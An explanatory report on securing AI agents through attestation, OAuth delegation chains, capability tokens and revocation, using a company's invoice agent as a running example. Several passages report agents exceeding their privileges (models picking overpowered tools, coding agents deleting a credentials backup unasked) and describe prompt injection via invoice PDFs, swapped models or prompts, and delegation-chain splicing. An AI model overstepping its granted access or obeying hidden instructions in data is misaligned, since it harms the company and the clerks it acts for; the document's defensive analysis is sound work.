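Companies already control access through OAuth, so an authorisation server needs a way to take attestation into account before it issues a token. *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) proposes one. The October draft has the consensus of the IETF's OAuth working group but is not yet a standard.

Each running copy of the agent generates its own key pair. It sends the public key, with evidence about its software, to a service called the client attester, which acts as the verifier in RATS. If the evidence is satisfactory, the client attester returns a signed statement containing the agent's OAuth client identifier, an expiry time and the copy's public key. The copy presents this statement to the authorisation server and signs a proof with its private key, so someone who steals only the statement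 cannot use it. The server can also identify both the product and the copy making the request, which the client identifier alone often does not distinguish.

The statement's value depends on the client attester. Looker and colleagues don't specify what the evidence must contain, so one company may base its statement on a hardware-signed measurement and another on much weaker evidence. They also allow a program with no backend service to attest to itself, which proves little more than that the program holds a key. The draft's sample statement, which is only an illustration, expires 24 years after it is issued. A company should choose a lifetime closer to hours, since the agent's software may change within a week.

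### Measured results and costs

Nguyen and Husain ran each of their attacks with five wordings on five models, three times each, and used a panel of five models to judge whether each attempt had failed. The table shows the share of attempts stopped before and after the researchers added a check of the model, tools and system prompt.

| Attack | Keys and certificates only | Software check added |
|---|---|---|
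| Replace the approved model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Replace the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hide an instruction in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores were predictable, because a changed file has a different hash and the simulation had no dishonest host. All the organisations ran inside one process that compared the values directly, so they exchanged no signed reports. The first column is more informative because, with no software check, the only defence was the model's own refusal to cooperate. Models given a malicious system prompt refused about a quarter of the time.

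Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used real hardware protection, running OpenClaw agents in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, to prove that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, had processed each response. Verification caught all ten altered guardrails and all 200 altered responses and attestation documents. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took five. Running inside the enclave made the agent and guardrail 25% to 38% slower. It also required a larger server, which raised the cost from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or from about $8 to $140 a month.

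The proof covers only part of the agent. The hardware measured the guardrail but not the agent's private instructions, and the model, GPT-5.1, ran at an outside provider. One of the guardrails tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

Bodea and colleagues built a system, Omega, that attested more, including the agent's code, the model and the GPU. The first check took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega stores these measurements and then measures only what is new, which adds about 200 milliseconds for each task's input and output. At 2,400 invoices a day, that is eight minutes of extra processing, spread over forty copies. Excluding measurement time, Omega was still on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers.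 The prototype also lacked the hardware barrier that the design puts between the agents and the software that supervises them, though Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add very little delay.

When a company hosts its own model, protection on the GPU also slows processing, and estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that NVIDIA's H100 processed 4% to 8% less text in a given time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on the same type of chip. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software.

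Configuration matters so much because every instruction to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, a program sent 181 separate instructions for each step of a model's work, and protection made it 2.41 times slower. When the program bundled them into one, it was only 1.04 times slower. This may partly explain why the studies disagree. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation itself or how long a protected machine takes to start.

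### Recognising a model by how it works

A company that rents its model can still look for signs of a change in the agent's behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions* (May 2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tried to identify models from the way they use websites. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon, for a total of 1,050 tasks. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. The researchers reduced each session to 41 measures, such as the average pause between clicks, and trained a classifier on half the tasks.

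The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often it is right when it names a model with the share of that model's sessions it finds. The average across the 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 for GLM-4.6V-Flash to 0.97 for Qwen3.5-27B. Timing was the strongest clue to which model was running. Random delays between actions lowered the classifier's performance, but retraining it on delayed sessions largely restored it.

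The method works much less well outside the setting it was trained in. In a test with six models and two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to a browser), a classifier scored about 0.8 on the harness it was trained on and between 0.10 and 0.21 on the other, where guessing would give 0.17. A classifier trained on one website scored below 0.30 on the other. Identification also takes many recorded events. The average score was 0.27 after ten events and 0.72 after a hundred.

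Maya's company would meet some of these conditions, since it controls the harness and the agent does the same job every day. It could record sessions with the approved model and compare later ones with them. But the company is mainly worried about a model it has never recorded, and the classifier is weakest in that case. For most models, it was only moderately better than chance at recognising that the model was unfamiliar. Seed-2.0-Lite was on average the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it. When it was left out of the training, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers also did not test whether different hardware at the vendor would change the timing. A sudden shift in the agent's timing is therefore a good reason to ask the vendor what has changed, but it does not prove that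 the vendor substituted another model.

### A correctly attested agent can still pay a fraudster

None of these checks would have stopped the false invoice for €4,900, because the agent that accepted it was the approved one. In Nguyen and Husain's figures, the software check likewise made no difference against instructions hidden in data. Attestation could do harm if the finance team took "approved release" to mean "safe" and looked less carefully at what the agent prepared.

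*Attestation is All You Need*, a November 2026 paper on agents in supercomputing centres, proposes extending attestation to behaviour, with evidence of whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from its authorised job. That could expose an invoice agent that began reading personnel files. It would probably miss the false invoice, because preparing payments is the agent's job.

A better argument for attestation is that it narrows the possible explanations after a failure. Suppose the company finds that copy 17 prepared a payment to the wrong account. Someone may have edited the prompt, replaced a tool or altered the program. The vendor may have changed the model, the invoice may have contained a hidden instruction, or the model may have misread a number. If the attestation result for copy 17 matches the approved release, the investigator can set aside the prompt, the program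 and the local tools, and start with the invoice and the PDF reader's output. If it doesn't match, the company knows which component changed and can check other payments made since the last matching result.

The investigator can rule out changes only to software that the company measured, and only as of the time it was measured. A measurement at eight in the morning doesn't rule out a change to the running program at ten. If the company rents its model, the investigator still can't rule out that the vendor switched it. The company must also have kept the result in audit records that nobody could alter afterwards.

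### When to pay for it, and what to do after an update

Hashing the program, prompt and tool list takes almost no effort, and a company should do it for any agent that can move money or change records. It catches attacks as well as accidental or well-meant changes, such as a colleague's small, unapproved edit to the prompt.

Hardware protection makes sense when the company has a reason to distrust whoever controls the machine, such as a cloud provider, an administrator who could profit from a false payment, or a business partner whose agent sends requests from its own servers. For Maya's agent, $140 a month is small compared with one fraudulent payment of €4,900, and a 38% delay hardly matters for invoices due in thirty days. An agent that only reads calendars rarely justifies the extra work. The case is also weaker if the model runs at a vendor that offers no attestation, because the model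 interprets the invoice and would be the one part left unprotected.

Every approved update changes the measurements, so the verifier will reject the new release unless the company first gives it new reference values. Finance IT should compute these values from the files it has tested. If it copies them from a running server, it may approve an attacker's changes along with its own. The verifier can accept prompt revisions 12 and 13 together while the forty copies restart, but the company needs a firm date for withdrawing revision 12. Otherwise an attacker could bring back the old release and exploit a flaw that the update fixed. Any mismatch that the update doesn't explain should restrict the agent to read-only access until someone finds the cause.

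Updates to a server's built-in software also change the measurements, and the company needs reference values from the manufacturer for those updates. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a common format for supplying these values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was still a draft in March 2026.

When a vendor updates a rented model, none of the company's hashes change. The company can ask for a fixed model version and for notice before the vendor withdraws it. It can also keep a set of old invoices with known correct answers, including a few fraudulent ones, and run the agent on them every week. A change in the results would be a reason for finance IT to stop relying on the tests it ran before approving the agent, though it would not identify the new model.

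## Passing authority from a person to an agent and on to other agents

The invoice agent's certificate and attestation result identify the software but not Maya, who gave it the work. The finance system needs separate evidence for the entry `on_behalf_of=maya` in its log, because otherwise the agent could write any name there.

South and colleagues made an early proposal for delegating authority to AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). According to Saavedra Martinez (2026) in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, the proposal extends familiar identity standards with agent credentials and delegation tokens. A delegation token links an agent to a human principal and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. Later proposals mostly keep that idea but differ on who may issue a token and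 how to cancel it.

### A token with two names

OAuth could already put the names of both the person and the agent in a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defined a request in which a program gives the authorisation server one token and receives a different one. The IETF published it as RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard. Maya's agent could use the exchange as follows.

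1. Maya signs in and starts the invoice agent, which receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorisation server as the *subject token*, which represents the person it is working for. It adds an *actor token*, which represents the agent itself.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya.
4. The server signs a new token for the finance system.

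The new token contains a list of entries, called claims. In readable form (a real token gives the expiry time as a number of seconds), it might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "login.company.example",
  "aud":   "finance-system",
  "exp":   "10:47:00",
  "sub":   "maya",
  "scope": "read_invoices prepare_payments_to_5000",
  "act":   { "sub": "finance/invoice-agent" }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorisation server, and the audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token. The subject (`sub`) is Maya. The `act` claim names the actor, which is the agent now using her authority.

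If the agent sends only the subject token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which has Maya's name and no `act` claim. Even when the agent sends both a subject token and an actor token, Jones and colleagues leave it to the server's policy whether the new token names both Maya and the agent. A company that buys a server with "Token Exchange support" should therefore check the tokens the server issues.

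In step 3, the server can base its decision on a `may_act` claim in Maya's original token, such as `"may_act": {"sub": "finance/invoice-agent"}`. This claim gives the agent permission to become the actor, whereas `act` records that it has done so. The standard makes `may_act` optional.

A second hop adds another layer. The invoice agent calls the PDF reader, and the reader has to fetch the file from the invoice mailbox. It exchanges the token it received from the invoice agent for one that the mailbox will accept:

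```
{
  "iss":   "login.company.example",
  "aud":   "invoice-mailbox",
  "exp":   "10:44:00",
  "sub":   "maya",
  "scope": "read_invoices",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance/pdf-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "finance/invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, the PDF reader, is making the request. The invoice agent, nested inside, acted before it. The sequence of grants from the first principal through each agent to the one that acts is called a delegation chain.

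Jones and colleagues require the mailbox to base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the mailbox cannot use the nested names to enforce a rule such as "refuse any request that came through an outside agent". If the company wants that rule, its authorisation server has to apply it before issuing the token. The restriction makes some sense, because the PDF reader proved its identity in this exchange, while the mailbox relies solely on the server for the identity of the agent before it. An investigator would still want to know who the earlier actors were.

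The second token has a narrower scope only because the company's server had a policy to narrow it. Jones and colleagues recommend limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but do not require each new token to permit less than the last.

### A valid signature on a false history

Suppose an attacker takes over a gateway that handles tokens for several agents. The gateway holds Maya's token from the invoice job and an actor token from the travel desk's booking agent, and the attacker submits the two together. Each token is genuine. A server that checks them one at a time will sign this:

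```
{
  "aud":   "finance-system",
  "sub":   "maya",
  "scope": "read_invoices",
  "act":   { "sub": "travel/booking-agent" }
}
```

Maya never gave the booking agent any work, but the signature is valid and the log will record that she did. Chhaya reported this weakness to the OAuth working group in February 2026 as "delegation chain splicing", after AI-assisted research. A server that required `may_act` would reject this exchange because Maya's token names only the invoice agent.

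Chains can also be misleading when there is no attacker. If the invoice agent hands its own bearer token to the PDF reader, and the mailbox accepts it, the PDF reader never appears in the record. If an agent exchanges its token twice, the server may nest the agent's name twice, which looks like a hand-over between two agents. The standard has no rule for merging the duplicates.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. They define six profiles that differ in how much of the chain a service may see. *OAuth Actor Receipts* adds independently signed evidence for each earlier hop, because a service that reads an `act` chain otherwise depends on the latest issuer to have copied it faithfully.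 Receipts would add little inside Maya's company, where one server signs every hop, but they become useful when the request has passed through servers that belong to different organisations.

### What the newer OAuth proposals repair

*OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the OAuth working group alone. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it has no official standing until a working group adopts it.

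An ordinary OAuth sign-in page names the application but not the agent. If the application hosts several agents, Maya consents without learning which of them will do the work. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, an individual draft from 2025, adds the agent's identifier to the request so that the page can show Maya which agent she is authorising. The resulting token names that agent as the actor.

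Suppose the invoice agent also needs purchase orders from an outside procurement service that Maya's company subscribes to. With ordinary OAuth, each clerk approves that connection separately, and the company has no central place to see or refuse it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) routes the request through the company's identity provider, which already signs staff in to the procurement service. The agent presents proof of Maya's sign-in to the identity provider and receives a grant, which it exchanges for an access token at the service. This method is informally called Cross-App Access.

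Identity chaining is the more general version, for any two organisations with their own authorisation servers. Without it, a supplier's server may not learn that Maya stands behind a request from her company's agent. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine Token Exchange with an older standard for signed grants. If Maya's agent needs to check a delivery in the supplier's portal, it works like this:

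1. The agent finds the address of the supplier's authorisation server.
2. It asks its own company's server to exchange its token for a grant addressed to the supplier's server. In the draft's example the grant lasts 60 seconds.
3. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's server.
4. That server checks the signature with the company's public key, works out which of its own accounts corresponds to Maya, and issues an access token for the portal.
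5. The agent uses the token to look up the delivery.

Both servers can change the claims they pass on. Maya may have a different account name at the supplier, and her company can remove details the supplier does not need. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also recommend that each grant name only one receiving server, so that the supplier cannot use the grant to pose as Maya's agent at a third company.

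*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a way to protect a request inside one organisation. A single payment may pass through half a dozen internal services, and if each forwards the same broad access token, one compromised service can steal the token or alter the invoice number. In the paper's design, the first service trades the access token for one that covers only this transaction. The new token contains Maya's identity, the purpose and fixed details such as the invoice number, and it lasts for minutes at most. A central token service signs it, so later services can detect any change.

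Every service receives the same Transaction Token, so authority does not shrink from one service to the next. The basic design also lacks separate fields for an agent and its principal. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding them. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), another individual draft, proposes consistent names across these formats. It distinguishes the registered client program, the principal who authorised the work and the actor doing it.

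| Proposal | Failure it repairs | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | The service cannot tell the agent from the person | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| On-behalf-of consent | The person approves an application without knowing which agent will act | Individual draft in February 2026 |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | The company cannot centrally control links between applications | Working-group draft, fourth revision, 21 May 2026 |
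| Identity chaining | The principal's identity is lost between organisations | Approved; in the RFC Editor's queue on 21 August 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | An internal service can steal a broad token or alter the request | Working-group consensus; awaiting a write-up on 21 August 2026, with submission planned for December |

Identity chaining was the furthest along of the newer proposals. The draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues needed only editing before publication as a Proposed Standard. Companies can try identity chaining now, since the IETF's review record lists implementations from Keycloak, Okta, Auth0 and Ping Identity, some of them assembled from existing features.

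### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With Token Exchange, an agent has to request a narrower token from the authorisation server each time it passes work to another agent. A capability token lets the agent make the narrower token itself. The token contains the permissions, and its holder can add restrictions but not remove them.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a short string that nobody can compute without a secret key. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a first signature from the token's identifier. Each holder that adds a restriction *c* uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

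*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The holder passes on the restrictions and only the latest signature. The recipient cannot delete the last restriction because it would need the previous signature, which it cannot calculate from the one it has. A service that knows *K* recomputes the whole series of signatures and compares the result with the signature it received.

Every service that checks macaroons needs the secret key *K*, and anyone with *K* can also forge them. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with a public key that can't be used to forge one. Each restriction goes into a new signed block at the end of the token, written in a small logic language that can express conditions such as "before noon" or "only these two tools".

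Both formats enforce attenuation, the rule that each grant in a delegation chain may narrow authority but never widen it. Let *P*ₙ be the set of permissions at hop *n*. The rule is

*P*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₙ

so everything permitted at one hop was also permitted at the hop before it. The checking service guarantees this by testing a request against every restriction in the token. If *C*ₙ₊₁ is the set of actions that the new restrictions allow, then *P*ₙ₊₁ = *P*ₙ ∩ *C*ₙ₊₁. An intersection cannot be larger than either of its parts.

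Suppose Maya passes work to the invoice agent, which calls the PDF reader, which starts a short-lived helper to read one blurred page.

| Hop | Holder | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maya | Read all invoices and orders; prepare payments up to €5,000; read her own mail |
| 1 | Invoice agent | Read all invoices and orders; prepare payments up to €5,000 |
| 2 | PDF reader | Read invoice 20817 |
| 3 | Page helper | Read page 2 of invoice 20817 |

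If the helper follows a malicious instruction on page 2 to prepare a payment, the finance system rejects the request, because the PDF reader's restriction already excluded payments. Even if the PDF reader wrote "may read all invoices" into the helper's block, the helper could still read only invoice 20817, because it can receive only permissions that the PDF reader has.

Attenuation limits each grant separately, not their combined total. The invoice agent could therefore authorize two helpers to prepare €5,000 each without breaking the rule. Attenuation also doesn't check whether a key is still valid or whether someone has withdrawn a grant. Saavedra Martinez writes the full check as a function, Verify(*C*, *π*, *Δ*, *P*, *S*), which returns true or false. Its inputs are the credentials (*C*), proof that the sender controls them (*π*), the ordered chain of grants (*Δ*), the service's policy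 (*P*), and status information recent enough to reveal a withdrawal (*S*). The subset rule is part of checking *Δ*.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026) built the Agent Identity Protocol (*AIP*), a complete protocol for agents, on top of Biscuit. It uses a short signed token for a single hop and a Biscuit token that grows with each hop for longer chains. The first block names whoever starts the chain and sets its scope, spending limit, expiry and maximum depth, which is three hand-overs by default. Each agent that passes work on appends a block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a written reason. The checking service rejects the token if a block widens the scope, exceeds the maximum depth or leaves the reason empty.

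In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend up to $5.00. It gives a research agent search and browsing with a limit of $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary helper only search with a limit of $0.10. When the helper finishes, it appends a completion block reporting that it spent $0.03. The helper signs that figure itself, so the block proves who made the report but not that it is true. Each token caps spending but doesn't track the total, which Prakash leaves to the software running the agents.

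Prakash tested AIP against six kinds of attack, a hundred times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six: a widened scope, an expired token, a wrong key and a tampered token. They missed an excessive number of hand-overs and an empty reason, but the rules against these are specific to AIP, so ordinary tokens would hardly be expected to enforce them. The tests show that the software enforces its rules against six expected attacks. They did not cover an agent that misuses permissions it legitimately holds, which Prakash says the protocol does not address.

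The protocol's measured overhead is very small. Checking a single-hop token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five took under a millisecond to check. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. At 2,400 invoices a day, it would add less than six seconds a day. All the tests ran on one laptop, so they exclude delays between real networks, and Prakash had no OAuth system for comparison.

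OAuth Token Exchange records the original chain in nested `act` claims whenever the server fills them in, so Prakash also overstates the case against OAuth by claiming that it leaves no such record. The better argument is that an OAuth client cannot narrow a token without going back to the server.

### Central issuing compared with self-narrowing tokens

| | Central server issues each token | Holder narrows its own token |
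|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The server can log or refuse every hand-over | The company may learn of a hand-over only when an agent uses the token |
| Revocation | The server can refuse the next token at once; tokens already issued may keep working | Usually waits for expiry, unless every service checks a list of cancelled tokens |
| Dependence on one server | An outage stops new hand-overs | Agents can delegate and services can check tokens during an outage |

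Revoking access through a central server is slower than it seems. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event, and cancelling Maya's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. Services can check each token with the server before accepting it, but this slows them down and makes a server outage more disruptive. They can also receive alerts through the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which DeCock describes and which lets one system alert others immediately when a session ends or a credential changes. An OpenID Foundation working group recommended a stricter version, meant to make different products work together, for final approval this summer.

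AIP relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent's identity document can point to a list of cancelled keys, but Prakash's software does not enforce checks against it.

Maya's company is better off with central issuing for hand-overs between standing agents, such as the invoice agent and the PDF reader, because it already runs the server and wants to see who is passing work to whom. Self-narrowing tokens make the most sense for helpers that run for only a few seconds, since requesting each token from the server adds delay and the token will expire before anyone could cancel it. The company can combine the two methods by having the server issue a short-lived token to the PDF reader, which then narrows it for its helpers. The server's log will not include those helpers, so the company has to record them some other way.

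### Two companies with no prior agreement

Identity chaining requires the supplier's server to trust the key of Maya's company before the request arrives, and to refuse any request whose subject it cannot identify. The Identity Assertion grant likewise works only with an identity provider that the receiving service already uses for sign-in. Neither helps when the agent contacts a supplier that has never dealt with the company.

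AIP removes part of this obstacle. An organisation publishes its agent's public key at a known address on its own website, and the supplier can fetch the key and check the whole token without a prior arrangement. The supplier then knows that whoever controls the website authorised the request, but still has no reason to honour it. Prakash objects that decentralised identifiers need some outside reason for trust, and the same objection applies to AIP.

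A signature from an unknown agent may be enough for a supplier to send it a price list. Before the supplier lets that agent order on credit, it needs what it would need from an unknown human buyer, such as a company registration, a credit check or a contract. Once the two companies have a contract, exchanging public keys takes little extra work.

The company also has to decide how much to reveal to the partner. A Transaction Token may describe the company's internal systems, so it should stay inside the company. DeCock describes another individual draft that would let the company's server take a Transaction Token, remove the internal details and issue a grant for the partner.

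### One agent that serves several people

The invoice agent works for forty clerks. Suppose copy 17 handles an invoice for Maya and then one for her colleague Tom, and still has both tokens in memory. A malicious instruction in the PDF of Tom's invoice could lead the agent to use Maya's token. The finance system would accept the token, and the log would record a payment made on Maya's behalf, even though she had nothing to do with it.

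A token has only one `sub` claim, so the agent cannot request a joint token for two clerks. The company can instead give each running copy of the agent one clerk's token at a time and have the copy discard it when the job ends. It can also tie the token to the job. If a Transaction Token contains invoice number 20817, a finance system that compares the numbers will reject it for invoice 20818. Relying on the agent's memory to keep the jobs apart is a weaker safeguard, because the malicious instruction is aimed at the model itself.

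### Work that continues after the person logs off

Maya starts a batch of sixty invoices at 17:20 and goes home at 17:30. The agent's token expires a few minutes later, with most of the batch unfinished. A refresh token, a long-lived credential that lets a program get new access tokens by itself, would let the agent continue. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise a supplier's server not to issue one to another company's client, because the client could keep getting access after the user has logged out or lost the right to it. The agent should instead go back to its own company's server for a new grant, which that server can refuse.

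*Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries evidence of the chain so far. A server can use it to issue the next grant without making Maya sign in again. Transaction Tokens also allow scheduled work. An internal service can request a token for a particular user when no user is present, and may support the request with a statement it signs itself. Tulshibagwale and colleagues call this impersonation. In that case, the evidence that Maya wanted the work done is the scheduler's own statement, so the company should also keep the instruction she gave.

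Logging off is a poor signal that the agent's authority should end, because Maya expects the batch to continue when she goes home, but not when she leaves the company. Her instruction should therefore expire at a set time, such as six the next morning, and the server should check at every renewal that her account is still open.

Renewal checks are not enough for actions that wait in a queue. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent above it changes its plan, and that withdrawing an approval may invalidate a message already in the queue. If an agent prepares a payment at 17:25 to go out at midnight, the finance system has to check the authority again at midnight.

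### Withdrawing one of two grants

The PDF reader works for both the invoice agent and the travel desk's booking agent. If the travel desk stops using the PDF reader and withdraws its grant, should the PDF reader lose its access?

A system that treats delegation as a tree will stop the PDF reader and everything below it, including the page helper reading Maya's invoice. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite error is under-revocation. If the reader had passed travel receipts to another company's agent, a system that can follow grants only within Maya's company would leave that agent running.

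Liu and colleagues draw the grants as a graph *G*, with an arrow from each party to the agent it authorised. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Let reach(*G*) be the set of all such agents. When someone withdraws the grant *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal but have none after it. Here the set is empty because the PDF reader still has its path through the invoice agent.

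When two parties withdraw their grants to an agent at the same moment, the system has to remove both grants before it works out which agents to stop. If the travel desk and accounts payable both withdraw from the PDF reader and the system handles each request separately, it finds each time that the other grant survives, so the reader keeps running with no one's authority. In 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, separate handling failed to stop at least one agent about 21% of the time.

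Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. They ran each combination 20 times and then simulated 1,960 withdrawals.

| Method | Withdrawals handled exactly | Shared agents correctly kept (of 320) |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | 320 |
| Stop everything below the withdrawn grant | 35.7% | 0 |
| Stop only agents inside the same organisation | 49.0% | Not reported |

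VERA scores perfectly by definition, since its rule is the standard for judging the other methods. The other methods' failures are more informative, though how often they fail depends on the workflows Liu and colleagues chose. They also examined public LangGraph applications. In the 18 graphs without loops, stopping everything below the grant gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the arrows.

VERA lets a service check an agent's authority from signed records, without asking a central server. When authority was withdrawn, finding the affected agents among 2,000 took about two milliseconds. Checking the signatures, which is done once per withdrawal, took just under half a second.

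The rule suits cases where any one grant is enough. If a payment needs approval from two people, withdrawing either approval should stop it. Liu and colleagues say such policies need a different formula. The company also has to apply the rule to each permission separately. A surviving grant from the invoice agent justifies letting the PDF reader open invoices, but not travel receipts.

VERA does not transmit notice that authority has been withdrawn. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for the delay by calculating how many actions could still occur, *v*(TTL + *δ*), where *v* is the rate of actions, TTL is how long a token lasts and *δ* is how long the notice takes to arrive. At 2,400 invoices in an eight-hour day, the forty copies together handle five a minute. With five-minute tokens and a one-minute delay, they could process 30 more invoices after the company withdraws their authority. With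 one-hour tokens, they could process 305.

### Whether Maya had the authority to give

Every check so far assumes that Maya had the right to grant the permissions she granted. Suppose she moves to the travel desk on 1 November and loses her right to prepare supplier payments. Her instruction to the invoice agent still has a valid signature and runs until March. Attenuation doesn't catch the change if the service compares the agent's permissions only with those Maya had when she signed.

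Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a paper from the company ChainIT, start one step earlier, with a versioned record of who in an organisation may do what, within which limits and during which period. A grant to an agent refers to that record. It also contains the purpose, the permitted recipients, the spending limits and whether the agent may delegate further. The grant is only evidence that Maya gave authority at some point. When the agent tries to act, the system looks up whether the organisation's record still supports the grant. In terms of the earlier formula, the agent's permissions at time *t* are

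*P*(agent, *t*) = *P*(grant) ∩ *P*(Maya, *t*)

and after 1 November this set no longer contains supplier payments.

For low-risk transactions, the service may rely on a recent copy of the record, while riskier ones can require a live check. Before approving a payment, the system reserves the amount against the total budget. This prevents two agents from both spending the same last €5,000, which per-token limits do not. The agent then receives a credential that works once, for one exact payment, and is invalid if the amount or bank account changes.

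ChainIT sells the platform that the paper describes, and the paper presents an architecture and an illustrative scenario but no test results. The design also brings back a central point of dependence, because a live check fails when the record is unavailable. Even when the record is available, the check is only as accurate as the record. If the personnel department enters Maya's transfer two weeks late, the system will keep approving her agent's payments for those two weeks.

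Maya's company can get much of the benefit from systems it already has. Its authorisation server can look up her current role and payment limit in the company directory whenever it issues or renews a token for her agent. If tokens last five minutes, her agent's authority would reflect her transfer within minutes of the directory being updated.

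## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

An up-to-date permission can still be far too broad. Maya's role lets her read every invoice and prepare any supplier payment up to €5,000, and an agent that receives all of her permissions has much more access than invoice 20817 requires. Under the principle of least privilege, which is decades older than AI agents, a program should have only the permissions its work needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is hard to apply to agents because an agent chooses how to do the work, and that choice also determines which permissions the work needs.

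Suppose the invoice arrives without an order number. The agent could search the purchase-order database by supplier and amount, or it could search Maya's mail. The second plan cannot succeed without her mailbox, but the task can. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Let *G* be the permissions the agent already has, *A*(*π*) the permissions that plan *π* requires, and Π(*g*, *q*) the plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*. The agent should look for a plan

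*π* ∈ Π(*g*, *q*) such that *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

and ask for more access only if it finds none.

Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the least power a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools when a less powerful one was enough for the job. Six broke the least-privilege rule in more than 30% of cases, and many switched to more powerful tools after a failure. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. Three deleted an old backup of credentials along with the rubbish, although no attacker was involved. The company therefore has to put the limits in the credential and in the services that accept it.

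### Five limits on one credential

The company has to decide which resources the agent may reach, what it may do with them, up to what amount, for how long, and who can use the credential. An ordinary OAuth scope defines the resources and actions only roughly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or the number of calls, and does not expire when the task is complete. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to use a bank's transfer function from permission to transfer $100 to Bob.

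The scope `prepare_payments_to_5000` in Maya's earlier token has its limit written into its name. That works for a limit known in advance, but nobody can define a new scope for every invoice. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension, let the agent ask for a structured description of one operation. The authorisation server could then issue a token like this:

```
{
  "aud": "finance-system",
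  "exp": "10:47:00",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "finance/invoice-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type":       "supplier_payment",
    "actions":    ["prepare"],
    "identifier": "invoice-20817",
    "max_amount": "EUR 4180",
    "payee":      "account on file for this supplier"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the agent's public key" }
}
```

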